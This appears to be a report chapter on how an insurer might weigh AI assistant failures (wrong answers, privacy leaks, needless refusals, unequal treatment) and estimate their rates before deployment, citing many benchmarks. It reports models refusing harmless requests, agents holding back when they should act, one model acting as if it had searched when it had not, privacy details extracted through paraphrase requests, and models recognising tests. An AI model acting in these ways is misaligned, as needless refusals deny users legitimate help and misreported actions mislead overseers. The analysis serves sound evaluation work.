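Directors will find it hard to set an exchange rate between percentage points, so it helps to convert the points into events. One point of needless refusals is 20,000 refusals a year, but the number of leaks in a point depends on the number of attacks. Suppose the board decides that one leak is as bad as 500 needless refusals. With 4,000 attacks a year, one point of leaks is 40 leaks, which are as bad as 20,000 refusals, so *w* is 1 and C is the best choice. With 10,000 attacks, *w* is 2.5 and A is best, and with 20,000 attacks, *w* is 5 and B is best. Even a board that is clear about its values therefore needs an estimate of the number of attacks before it can choose a model.

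The weights of 1 are exchange rates too. They count a wrong answer as no worse than a refusal, although a customer who is refused can phone instead, while one who gets a wrong answer may not realize it is wrong. If the insurer gave wrong answers a weight of 3, C would stay first until *w* reached 3.33.

A weighted total can also rule out a good compromise. If model A refused 6 per cent of legitimate questions instead of 4, it would not have the best total at any value of *w*, even though neither B nor C would beat it on every dimension. A firm that mainly wants to avoid a serious weakness may therefore prefer a different rule.

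### Dominance

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. A buyer can drop a dominated model without setting an exchange rate. None of the insurer's three models dominates another, but dropping dominated models can shorten a longer list considerably. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models for needless refusals and for harmful compliance (producing unsafe content in response to a harmful prompt). These are five of their results on one benchmark, OR-Bench.

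| Model | Harmless prompts refused (per cent) | Harmful prompts answered unsafely (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Qwen dominates Llama and Airavata. Falcon and DeepSeek remain because each beats Qwen on one measure. To choose among these three, a buyer needs only a very rough exchange rate between the two kinds of failure. If the buyer takes a weighted sum of the two failure percentages, Qwen wins unless a percentage point of one failure is more than about 54 times as bad as a point of the other. Falcon's advantage on harmful prompts is uncertain, since Al Hasan and Biswas found that the two language models they used as judges often disagreed about harmful compliance, though they agreed closely about needless refusals.

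### Veto thresholds

Suppose the insurer sets a veto threshold on every dimension. It keeps the 5 per cent limit for wrong answers that it derived from its tolerance, and stipulates limits of 1 per cent for leaks, 3 points for the group gap and 10 per cent for needless refusals. Models A and C leak too often, so only B remains, even though it gives the most wrong answers and the most refusals of the three.

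Vetoes can do harm when a good model narrowly misses one threshold. Suppose model F has 1 per cent wrong answers, 1.1 per cent leaks, a group gap of half a point and 1 per cent refusals. The veto on leaks rejects F and leaves the insurer with B. With B, 18 customers a year are expected to lose more than £500, compared with 4 under F, and there are 180,000 needless refusals instead of 20,000, but the insurer avoids 6 leaks per thousand attacks. Under this rule, a small excess over 1 per cent outweighs any number of refusals, while reducing leaks from 0.9 to 0.1 per cent does nothing to improve a model's ranking.

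As a partial remedy, the FSB's June consultation suggests that firms set thresholds on every relevant dimension of performance to show which results are acceptable, which need further investigation and which indicate significant problems. The insurer could then send any model with a leak rate between 1 and 1.5 per cent to its risk committee instead of rejecting it. The FSB generally prefers firms to set thresholds before they see a model's outputs, which would stop a manager from widening that range to avoid rejecting a model they favour.

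Researchers also use vetoes. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares methods for making language models refuse certain kinds of harmful request, and classes a method as infeasible for deployment if the model then refuses more than 10 per cent of harmless requests. In several tests, two rival methods made models refuse more harmful requests but exceeded the limit.

### Priority orders

In a *strict priority order*, the buyer ranks the dimensions, chooses the best model on the first, and uses the second only to break ties. The insurer would choose B if it put privacy or the group gap first, and C if it put wrong answers or refusals first. The other dimensions would not affect the choice, because no two models tie on any dimension. If privacy came first, the insurer would choose a model whose leak rate was a hundredth of a point lower, however many more wrong answers it gave.

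The insurer could soften the rule by treating small differences as ties. For example, it could compare two models on wrong answers if their leak rates are within a chosen margin, and on privacy otherwise. It would still choose B with a margin of 1 point, but would choose A with a margin of 2 points. With a margin of 3.5 points, A beats B on wrong answers, C beats A on wrong answers, and B beats C on privacy, so there is no winner. A priority order is most useful when the first dimension matters more than all the others combined, and few boards would say that a difference of a fraction of a point matters that much.

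### Comparing whole distributions of scores

A failure rate counts an error that costs a customer £50 the same as one that costs £20,000. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, compare the whole distribution of a model's scores instead. Suppose testers mark each answer, and higher marks are better. Model X has *first-order stochastic dominance* over model Y if, for every mark *m*:

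probability that X scores *m* or less ≤ probability that Y scores *m* or less

Anyone who prefers higher marks would then choose X. *Second-order stochastic dominance* is easier to satisfy. It requires the average of the worst *p* of X's marks to be at least as high as the same average for Y, for every share *p* between 0 and 1. Anyone who prefers higher marks and dislikes risk would then choose X. Nitsure and colleagues call this average of the worst results the *tail value at risk*.

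Suppose X gets 8 out of 10 for every answer, while Y gets 10 for 60 per cent of its answers and 4 for the rest. Y gives the better answer 60 per cent of the time, so it has the higher win rate. But Y averages 4 over its worst 40 per cent of answers and 7.6 over all of them, both below X's 8, so X dominates Y at the second order. Nitsure and colleagues found a real case when they ranked 12 models on instruction following. Flan-T5 came close to last in their other rankings but sixth by win rate, which doesn't measure how bad a model's failures are.

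Often neither model dominates the other. In that case, Nitsure and colleagues calculate how far each model falls short of dominating each of the others, and rank the models by their average shortfall. To cover several metrics, they convert each score into a percentile among all the models' scores and combine the percentiles with weights that reflect the user's priorities. The method therefore still needs exchange rates between metrics. Because the percentiles depend on which models are compared, adding a model that wouldn't be chosen could also change the order of the others.

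Their main formula also does not account for whether failures on different metrics coincide. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that does, by comparing models on several metrics jointly. The overlap would matter to the insurer if the customers who got wrong answers were also the ones who got refusals.

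The insurer can't benefit from this yet, because it records only whether an answer was right or wrong. With two possible outcomes, both kinds of stochastic dominance reduce to comparing failure rates. If the insurer's testers also estimated how much each wrong answer could cost a customer, it could see whether a model with few errors makes unusually expensive ones.

### Which risks a firm may trade

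The law rules out some trades, even if the insurer's calculations favour them. The FSB notes that following its practices does not release a firm from legal requirements, and that bias in an AI model can lead to legal breaches or discrimination. If the assistant unlawfully gave customers of one ethnic group worse service, the insurer could not defend itself by showing that everyone got faster answers. Duties not to discriminate and to protect personal data are therefore constraints that exclude some options before the insurer weighs the rest. The insurer can trade off cost, speed and most refusals. A customer whose question is refused and who has to telephone instead has usually lost a few minutes, and the insurer can decide how much of this inconvenience to accept for a safer service.

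The law rarely sets the threshold, though. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires security appropriate to the risk and allows firms to consider the cost of implementation, so the duty involves some balancing. A lawyer can tell the insurer that it must protect customer records, but probably can't say that leaks in 1 per cent of attack tests are lawful and leaks in 1.1 per cent are not. The 1 per cent threshold is the insurer's own interpretation of its duty, and the insurer should record its reasons for choosing it.

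Refusals can also be discriminatory if they fall mainly on one group. In tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 per cent of those that mentioned Latino people, compared with 8.6 per cent overall. An insurer that accepted a 9 per cent refusal rate in exchange for better privacy might be accepting nearly twice that rate for some customers. Its score for the group gap would show this only if its testers counted refusals as incorrect answers.

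### What fewer harmful answers cost in refusals

The board's exchange rate determines how many extra refusals the insurer would accept for better safety, but how many it has to accept depends on the models available. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and harmful compliance across their 21 models. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot and also found almost none (−0.10). But within single model families they found a strong trade-off, in which versions that obeyed fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation was −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models.

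In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested 24 models on newly generated prompts and found that the link between safe responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones was also strong across developers. Claude 3.5 responded safely to 99.3 per cent of harmful prompts but refused almost a third of harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered every harmless prompt but responded safely to only 55.5 per cent of harmful ones. The trade-off was less severe for Claude 4.5, which responded safely to 93.2 per cent of harmful prompts and answered 96.8 per cent of harmless ones.

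One possible explanation is that models differ in quality as well as caution. A better model can do well on both measures, which hides the trade-off in a mixed group, while models from one developer may differ mainly in caution. A buyer comparing several vendors may therefore find a model that is better on both measures, but one choosing among a single vendor's versions should expect a trade-off. The figures for single families are a rough guide because each rests on only seven models. Deniz and colleagues also favoured prompts on which models disagreed, which may have made the link look stronger.

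*OPIUM* (2026) measures the trade-off within one model, Qwen2.5-7B. It first tests a *refusal vector*, an adjustment to the model's internal activity that makes it more likely to refuse. This reduced the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, but also reduced the share of harmless requests it answered in full from 56.3 to 38.4 per cent, a loss of about one point for each point gained. With the paper's own method, harmful compliance fell only to 27.5 per cent, but full answers to harmless requests rose to 61.3 per cent, so the adjusted model beat the original on both measures. The gains on a second model were smaller. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor can improve a model before accepting its refusals as necessary for safety.

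A model can also refuse often without refusing the right things. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests this with prompts about biological research. It uses Youden's J, which is usually the share of positive cases a test correctly flags minus the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 although it refused about half as often, and Kimi K2.6 refused most often but scored close to zero. Youden's J sets a fixed trade-off between the two kinds of error, since it gives a percentage point of missed refusals the same weight as a percentage point of needless ones.

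The insurer's main concern is a different kind of refusal, in which the assistant declines to answer because its documents do not support a reliable answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in an earlier and separate *RefusalBench*, altered questions and documents so that some answers became ambiguous, contradictory or impossible to find. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3 per cent of the cases where it should have, but it refused more than 60 per cent of the questions it could have answered. An insurer that counted only wrong answers would rate the model highly, even though most of its customers would have to phone for an answer.

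AI agents can also be overcautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests agents on 106 scenarios in which they must either act or hold back. They held back in 28.1 per cent of the cases where they should have acted, and acted in 1.0 per cent of the cases where they should have held back. This balance may suit an agent that pays claims, but probably not one that only books appointments.

Accepting more refusals does not necessarily improve privacy. In the tests by Deniz and colleagues, GPT-120B had the best score on harmful prompts, 99.4 per cent, but withheld personal details in only 33.1 per cent of the privacy tests. Averaged over all models, requests to paraphrase a confidential record extracted the details 93.9 per cent of the time, presumably because such requests look harmless. The insurer can justify accepting model B's refusals only because it measured B's leaks separately.

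### Explainability against performance

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how a model produces its output. The FSB says that firms may trade it against performance where this is justified, and that the right balance depends on the use. In some kinds of fraud detection, a model that predicts better may be worth using even if nobody can fully explain it. Decisions about credit or insurance cover can greatly affect customers, so they may call for more explainability. If two models perform about equally well, firms may choose the more explainable one.

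According to the FSB, a firm can compensate for poor explainability with other safeguards, such as more testing, closer human oversight or stricter limits on use. If these can't bring the risk within its appetite and tolerance, the firm should consider a more explainable model, or a system without AI, "even if performance is inferior". In one of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank tested a machine learning model for its trading business. The model did not consistently outperform the existing non-AI model and was harder to assess, so the bank postponed deploying it.

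The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, objected to part of this in its reply to the consultation. GFMA (2026) argues that explainability should not be a general constraint on using less explainable models where performance, risk and business objectives justify them and suitable controls are in place. The two positions are fairly close, since both allow a less explainable model with adequate safeguards. Neither specifies who decides what is adequate. An insurer that can't explain why its assistant told a customer that flood damage was covered could still check the answer against the policy. A model's unexplained decision to refuse the customer cover would be harder to check.

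### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors face a similar trade when a test is imperfect. The less evidence they require before treating, the fewer sick people they miss, but the more healthy people they treat. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed *decision curve analysis*, a way to compare tests and prediction models. It derives the exchange rate from a doctor's judgment of how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. This likelihood is the *threshold probability*, *p*.

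At the threshold, the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. The expected gain if the patient is sick must therefore equal the expected harm if the patient is healthy:

*p* × gain from treating a sick patient = (1 − *p*) × harm from treating a healthy one

So the harm of one unnecessary treatment is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times the gain from one necessary treatment. The *net benefit* of a test given to *N* patients is:

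net benefit = (sick patients treated ÷ *N*) − (healthy patients treated ÷ *N*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* gives two examples of the trade-off a threshold implies. Someone who would send a sample for further examination at a 5 per cent chance of cancer treats a missed cancer as about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary examination. At a 30 per cent threshold, the ratio is about 2.33.

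The insurer could use the same method to decide how readily its assistant should decline to answer. Suppose the assistant would get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. A strict setting prevents 40 of these wrong answers but needlessly refuses 90 questions, while a lenient setting prevents 30 and needlessly refuses 20. The last two columns show the net benefit per 1,000 questions, measured in wrong answers prevented.

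| Setting | Wrong answers prevented | Needless refusals | Net benefit, *p* = 10 per cent | Net benefit, *p* = 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient | 30 | 20 | 27.8 | 25 |
| Strict | 40 | 90 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Refuse everything | 50 | 950 | −55.6 | −187.5 |

The strict setting prevents 10 more wrong answers than the lenient one but causes 70 more needless refusals, or seven for each wrong answer prevented. This ratio corresponds to refusing when the chance of being wrong is at least 12.5 per cent. A manager who wants the assistant to refuse at 10 per cent would accept nine needless refusals to prevent one wrong answer, and so should choose the strict setting. A manager who would refuse only at 20 per cent would accept just four, and should choose the lenient setting.

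The method doesn't determine what the rate should be. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast irradiation, points out that the gain and the harm are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Researchers therefore usually calculate the net benefit for a range of thresholds. For example, *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds from 5 to 20 per cent. These are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8 to 3.5 per cent, but below the point at which it would be unreasonable not to intervene. The insurer could do the same. But the formula covers only two kinds of error, so the insurer would need further rates for leaks and unequal treatment.

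### Whether unlike harms can share a scale

Every choice between models implies a rate for trading one kind of failure against another. This is the usual reply to people who object that no number could measure both a leaked medical claim and a refused question about a deductible. If an insurer adds up its scores with the other weights at 1 and chooses B over A, it has treated a point of leaks as worth at least three points of other failures, whether or not anyone wrote this down.

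Leaving the rates unstated can also be wasteful. Suppose the claims department would accept 100 more refusals to prevent one leak, while the sales department already accepts 1,000. If claims became just strict enough to prevent one more leak and sales just lenient enough to allow one more, the insurer would have the same number of leaks and 900 fewer refusals. Nobody would notice this unless both departments expressed their choices in the same terms.

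This reply shows that choices imply limits on a rate, but not that one correct rate exists. Philosophers test for one with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a director can't say whether one leak is worse than 500 needless refusals. If the two were equally bad, cutting the refusals to 490 would make the leak clearly worse. But the director may well be just as unsure about 490, which suggests that the two harms were never equal and that no exact rate exists. Alternatively, a rate might exist and the director might not know it. In either case, a range is more honest than a single figure.

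A more serious objection is that adding up harms allows many small ones to outweigh a grave one. At 500 refusals per leak, preventing 160,000 needless refusals would justify 320 more leaks. That may be acceptable if each leak reveals the make of someone's car, but not if one of them reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner, however many telephone calls are saved. Fischhoff's view that a technology must benefit everyone it affects would also rule out such a trade.

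The insurer can answer much of this objection by separating leaks by severity. It could set a veto threshold for attacks that reveal a protected address, or deny the assistant access to such addresses, and use an exchange rate only for minor leaks. A common scale is most defensible for harms that are small, reversible and easy to compensate, because a mistaken rate then does limited damage. For grave harms, a constraint is safer, even though it will sometimes exclude a model that is better on average.

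### Who sets the rate

If nobody sets the rates deliberately, the analyst who builds the spreadsheet sets them by leaving every weight at 1. The analyst may understand the tests better than anyone else at the insurer, but has no authority to decide how many refusals should count as much as one leak. The FSB says that the use case determines how a firm weights the dimensions of performance, and it makes the board and senior management responsible for setting the overall approach to AI. GFMA wants boards to concentrate on strategy, risk appetite and accountability, and to leave the approval of individual models to others.

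It makes sense for the board to approve the constraints and a range for each important exchange rate between risks, and for managers to choose a model within them. Lawyers advise on which constraints the law requires, and the board can't trade those away. If different rates within an approved range favor different models, managers refer the choice back to the board.

Directors will give better answers if managers describe the consequences of a choice instead of asking for a weight, because directors can judge consequences without knowing what *w* is. With 10,000 attacks a year, for example, moving from model A to model B would prevent about 150 leaks and halve the gap between customer groups, but would cause 100,000 more needless refusals and two more losses above £500. Ideally, managers would present such choices without naming the models, so that nobody adjusts the rate to suit a preferred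 vendor.

Customers suffer both the leaks and the refusals but have no vote on the board. The insurer could put the same choices to a panel of customers, including people for whom a leak would be dangerous and people who find it hard to use the telephone. The panel members may well disagree with one another, and the board would still have to decide and answer for the result.

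## Estimating harm in use when no base rate exists

To apply the board's exchange rates, the insurer has to estimate the numbers of leaks, refusals and losses before the assistant has answered any customers. It lacks a *base rate of harm*, meaning how often a given harm occurs per use in deployment. Car insurers can estimate next year's crashes from decades of claims, but few firms have comparable records of what happened after a chat assistant was wrong about flood cover. The UK government notes the lack of historical data on AI projects in its toolkit, and tells teams to combine past data on the service, tests of the model, expert judgement and trials during development.

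Without a base rate, the insurer can build an estimate from four factors:

expected harms a year = exposure × failure rate on such uses × share of failures that safeguards miss × chance that a missed failure causes harm

This formula generalises the calculation behind the insurer's 5 per cent threshold. For losses above £500 with model A, it gives 100,000 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 16.

Each factor depends on the ones before it. The last, for example, is the chance that an error the reviewers missed causes a loss, which may differ from the chance for wrong answers in general. If reviewers catch absurd mistakes but miss plausible ones, customers are more likely to act on the errors that reach them. An insurer that took its 4 per cent from a study of all wrong answers would then underestimate its losses.

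### Exposure and published prevalence figures

The insurer can estimate its exposure to coverage questions fairly well, because customers already ask them by phone and email. It can take a sample of past enquiries and count those where the answer could affect a repair or a claim. The main uncertainty is whether customers will ask more questions, or different ones, once they can get an answer at any hour.

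Some developers publish figures from their own traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of three kinds of distress.

| Possible sign | Users active in a week (per cent) | Messages (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.03 |

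These figures mostly measure exposure rather than rates of harm. They include a user who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets the number of a crisis helpline, even though ChatGPT responded as it should. The unit also matters, because the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages. Multiplying a number of messages by the figure for users would therefore give seven times too many messages with such signs.

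Rare events are also hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 80 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,080 messages, so an uncorrected count would be almost 11 times the true number.

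An average over all traffic can be a poor guide to a specialised service. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the assistant could undermine users' beliefs, values or actions. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the conversations and carried minimal risk, while about 8 per cent of those on relationships and lifestyle showed some potential for this harm. Across all subjects, it estimated that about one in 1,300 conversations (76,000 in 100 million) had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, but a firm running a relationship advice service would be wrong to use that average.

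For privacy leaks, exposure is the number of attacks, and the insurer has much less evidence for estimating it. The number also depends on the model, because attackers return to a system that has leaked data. If someone extracts a customer's address on Monday and posts the method online, the insurer could see more attacks by Friday than in the whole previous year.

### Why hard tests overstate failure and easy ones understate it

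Suppose 90 per cent of customers' coverage questions are routine and 10 per cent are hard, perhaps because two clauses of the policy interact. Model A gets 1 per cent of the routine questions and 31 per cent of the hard ones wrong. Its failure rate in use is then:

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 31 = 4 per cent

If half the test questions were hard, the same model would get 16 per cent wrong and exceed the 5 per cent threshold. If all of them were routine, it would get 1 per cent wrong and pass. A much worse model that got 61 per cent of hard questions wrong would also get 1 per cent wrong on the routine test and pass, even though it would fail on 7 per cent of customers' questions and cause 28 losses a year.

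Testers have good reason to favour hard questions, which reveal more faults for the same effort. If they report results separately for each type of question, the insurer can correct for this emphasis by weighting each type's failure rate by that type's share of real enquiries, as in the formula above.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give both kinds of figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The hard prompts come from real conversations in which models had misbehaved.

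| Type of content | Failures on hard prompts (per cent) | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 21.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7 | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0 | 11.4 |

The failure rate for violence is more than 1,200 times as high on the hard prompts as in real use, but for sexual content it is only about 60 times as high. Much of the gap arises because most replies in real use have nothing to do with violence. A buyer therefore can't convert a score on hard prompts into a rate in use by dividing it by a standard number. A hard test can also understate the rate in use. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt on non-violent wrongdoing but still failed in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies, presumably because users asked for things that the test did not include.

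Hard tests can also mislead about which model is better. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the hard prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6 to 3.9 per cent, while failures in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Even when a hard test shows the right direction, it can misstate the size of the change. On OpenAI's hard test of emotional reliance, an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory responses from 50 to 3 per cent, a reduction of 94 per cent, but the estimated reduction in real traffic was about 80 per cent. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

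### Tests built from real conversations

A more direct way to estimate a failure rate is to test the new model on past conversations with real users. Williams and colleagues call this *deployment simulation*. They take a random sample of these conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast failure rate. After release, the same checks on real traffic show how accurate the forecast was.

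The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. For prohibited content, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the hard prompts. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

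Some forecasts were much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. In these cases, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, and estimate that an accurate copy of the software would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor also worked fairly well. The simulation beat this assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, but in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

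Models are also less likely to recognise the simulation as a test, which is an advantage because they might behave differently if they did. When GPT-5.2 was asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones.

The insurer could run its own customers' past emails and call transcripts through all three models and have claims staff mark the answers. This would probably give it a better estimate of the failure rate than any published benchmark. But if the estimate for model A were too low by the median factor of 1.5, the true rate of wrong answers would be 6 per cent. Expected losses would then be 24 instead of 16, which is above the tolerance of 20.

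A firm without suitable records would have to use someone else's conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, so it may be a worse guide to what people ask an insurer.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

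OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Wrong answers about cover are far more common than that, but the insurer may also worry about failures too rare to appear in any test it could afford, such as leaking a protected address.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from tests in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. They call the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt its *elicitation probability*, *p*. A larger sample of prompts usually contains a more dangerous worst prompt, and its probability tends to rise in a regular way:

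−log(−log *p*) rises in a straight line with log *n*

Here *n* is the number of prompts, and each tenfold increase in *n* divides −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a *p* of 0.1 per cent and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of 1 per cent. Using natural logarithms, −log *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a *p* of about 4.6 per cent for the worst prompt in 10,000, and dividing once more gives about 13 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

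Jones and colleagues tested the method with prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to the ten most dangerous prompts in samples of 100 to 1,000, then forecast the value for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error on a logarithmic scale was about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts.

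Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. These forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate a very small elicitation probability for a single prompt without sampling millions of harmless answers. The researchers adjust the model to make harmful answers more common, collect some, and correct for the adjustment. If a harmful answer is 10,000 times as likely from the adjusted model as from the original, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a case.

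Such forecasts help most when future prompts resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two sets of prompts differ, and attackers change their prompts in response to the model. A tenfold error is tolerable for a developer who wants to know whether any failure will happen among billions of messages, but it is too large for an insurer that has to tell 16 losses a year from 24.

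### How many failures the safeguards miss

The insurer can measure the share of failures that reviewers miss directly, by slipping known wrong answers into their queue. If it plants 200 and the reviewers catch 180, they have missed 10 per cent. With a sample this small, the true share could reasonably be from 7 to 15 per cent, so model A's expected losses could be from 11 to 24. The reviewers should not know which answers are planted, and the errors should be ones that the shortlisted models made, because invented errors may be easier to spot.

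Measuring the share also requires agreement on what counts as a failure. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge responses to conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Claims staff may agree more easily on whether a policy covers a burst pipe, but policies contain ambiguous clauses. If two experienced employees disagree about the right answer, the insurer can't tell whether the assistant was wrong or whether the reviewer missed an error.

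Some failures can't be detected from the conversation alone. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collects users' reports on their conversations with language models, describes a conversation that looked productive and got a positive rating. Only the user's later note on the outcome revealed the failure, which a reviewer or automatic filter checking the text would have missed.

### From a missed failure to a harm

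Incident databases are an obvious but imperfect source for the last factor, the chance that a missed failure causes harm. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database (AIID) records alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles about the same event. Both sometimes treat a series of related events as one story, so even the number of incidents depends partly on how journalists wrote about them.

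The larger problem is that these databases count incidents but not uses. Suppose one assistant has 30 recorded incidents in 3 billion conversations, and another has 3 in 100 million. The first has ten times as many incidents but a third of the rate. Someone who saw only the incident counts would wrongly choose the second, and vendors rarely publish conversation counts in a form that would correct the mistake.

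Many incidents never reach a database. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that reporting to AIID and a similar collection, AIAAIC, is voluntary and that nobody has an incentive to report. In May 2024, AIID held 657 reports and AIAAIC held 905. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases depend on media coverage and therefore overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A customer who loses £700 over a burst pipe is unlikely to make the news. If the insurer found five cases like its own and did not know whether people report 1 per cent or 50 per cent of such cases, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 500.

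The reports also lack the activity logs and system details that an investigator would need, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). The insurer often couldn't tell whether a similar firm's safeguards had failed or had never existed. Incident databases still show what can go wrong, so a risk team should read them before it draws up its list of dimensions.

Court records have the same gap. OpenAI reports that a court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. The number of cases depends on how many people are harmed, and also on how many connect a harm with a chatbot and find a lawyer willing to sue. Claims under insurance policies that cover AI errors would put a monetary value on the losses. But they would leave out any loss that was excluded or too small to claim, and the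 insurer might know how many businesses it covers without knowing how many answers their assistants give.

All these sources start from a harm and work backward. To estimate the chance that an error causes harm, a researcher has to start from a sample of errors and follow each one forward. In medicine, this would mean taking wrong answers about doses and finding out how many patients took the wrong dose and how many of those fell ill. In law, it would mean taking invented citations and finding out how many reached a judge and affected a case. The sample has to include errors that caused no harm, because they are part of the denominator.

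Conversation logs alone are not enough to estimate harm in use. *Who's in Charge?* points out that people who regret something they did after talking to an assistant may never return to say so. Its count of cases where harm visibly occurred is therefore probably too low.

The insurer could do a small study of this kind before launch, using mistakes made by its telephone staff. Suppose it finds 200 recorded calls in which an employee gave a wrong answer about cover and nobody corrected it, and 8 of those customers lost more than £500. The estimated rate of harm is then 4 per cent, with a plausible range from about 2 to 8 per cent, and the threshold on wrong answers would be somewhere between 2.5 and 10 per cent. Telephone customers may not be a good guide to chat customers, because people may trust a written answer more than a spoken one, or may be quicker to check an answer from a machine.

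### Structured expert elicitation

Where records are missing, the insurer can ask people who know how customers behave. *Structured expert elicitation* is a set of methods for turning their judgements into numbers while limiting common biases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the material alone, makes an estimate and writes down the reasons. The group then discusses where the estimates differ, and each expert privately makes a second estimate. The organisers combine these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

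To reduce overconfidence, the organisers can ask each expert for four numbers instead of one: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies within the range.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used this protocol to link a test score to a probability of harm. They asked cybersecurity experts to consider a criminal group that has got into a large company's systems by tricking an employee, and to estimate how likely the group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. Professional forecasters had earlier put the chance without a model at 25 per cent. The experts saw five tasks from the Cybench benchmark, in order of difficulty, and for each one assumed that it was the hardest task the model could solve.

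Nine experts attended the two-hour online workshop, in two groups. They had 15 minutes for each task, half of it for reading and a first estimate, five minutes for group discussion, and the rest for a final estimate. Two experts left after an hour, and Murray and colleagues excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. These are the remaining experts' final estimates for the first three tasks.

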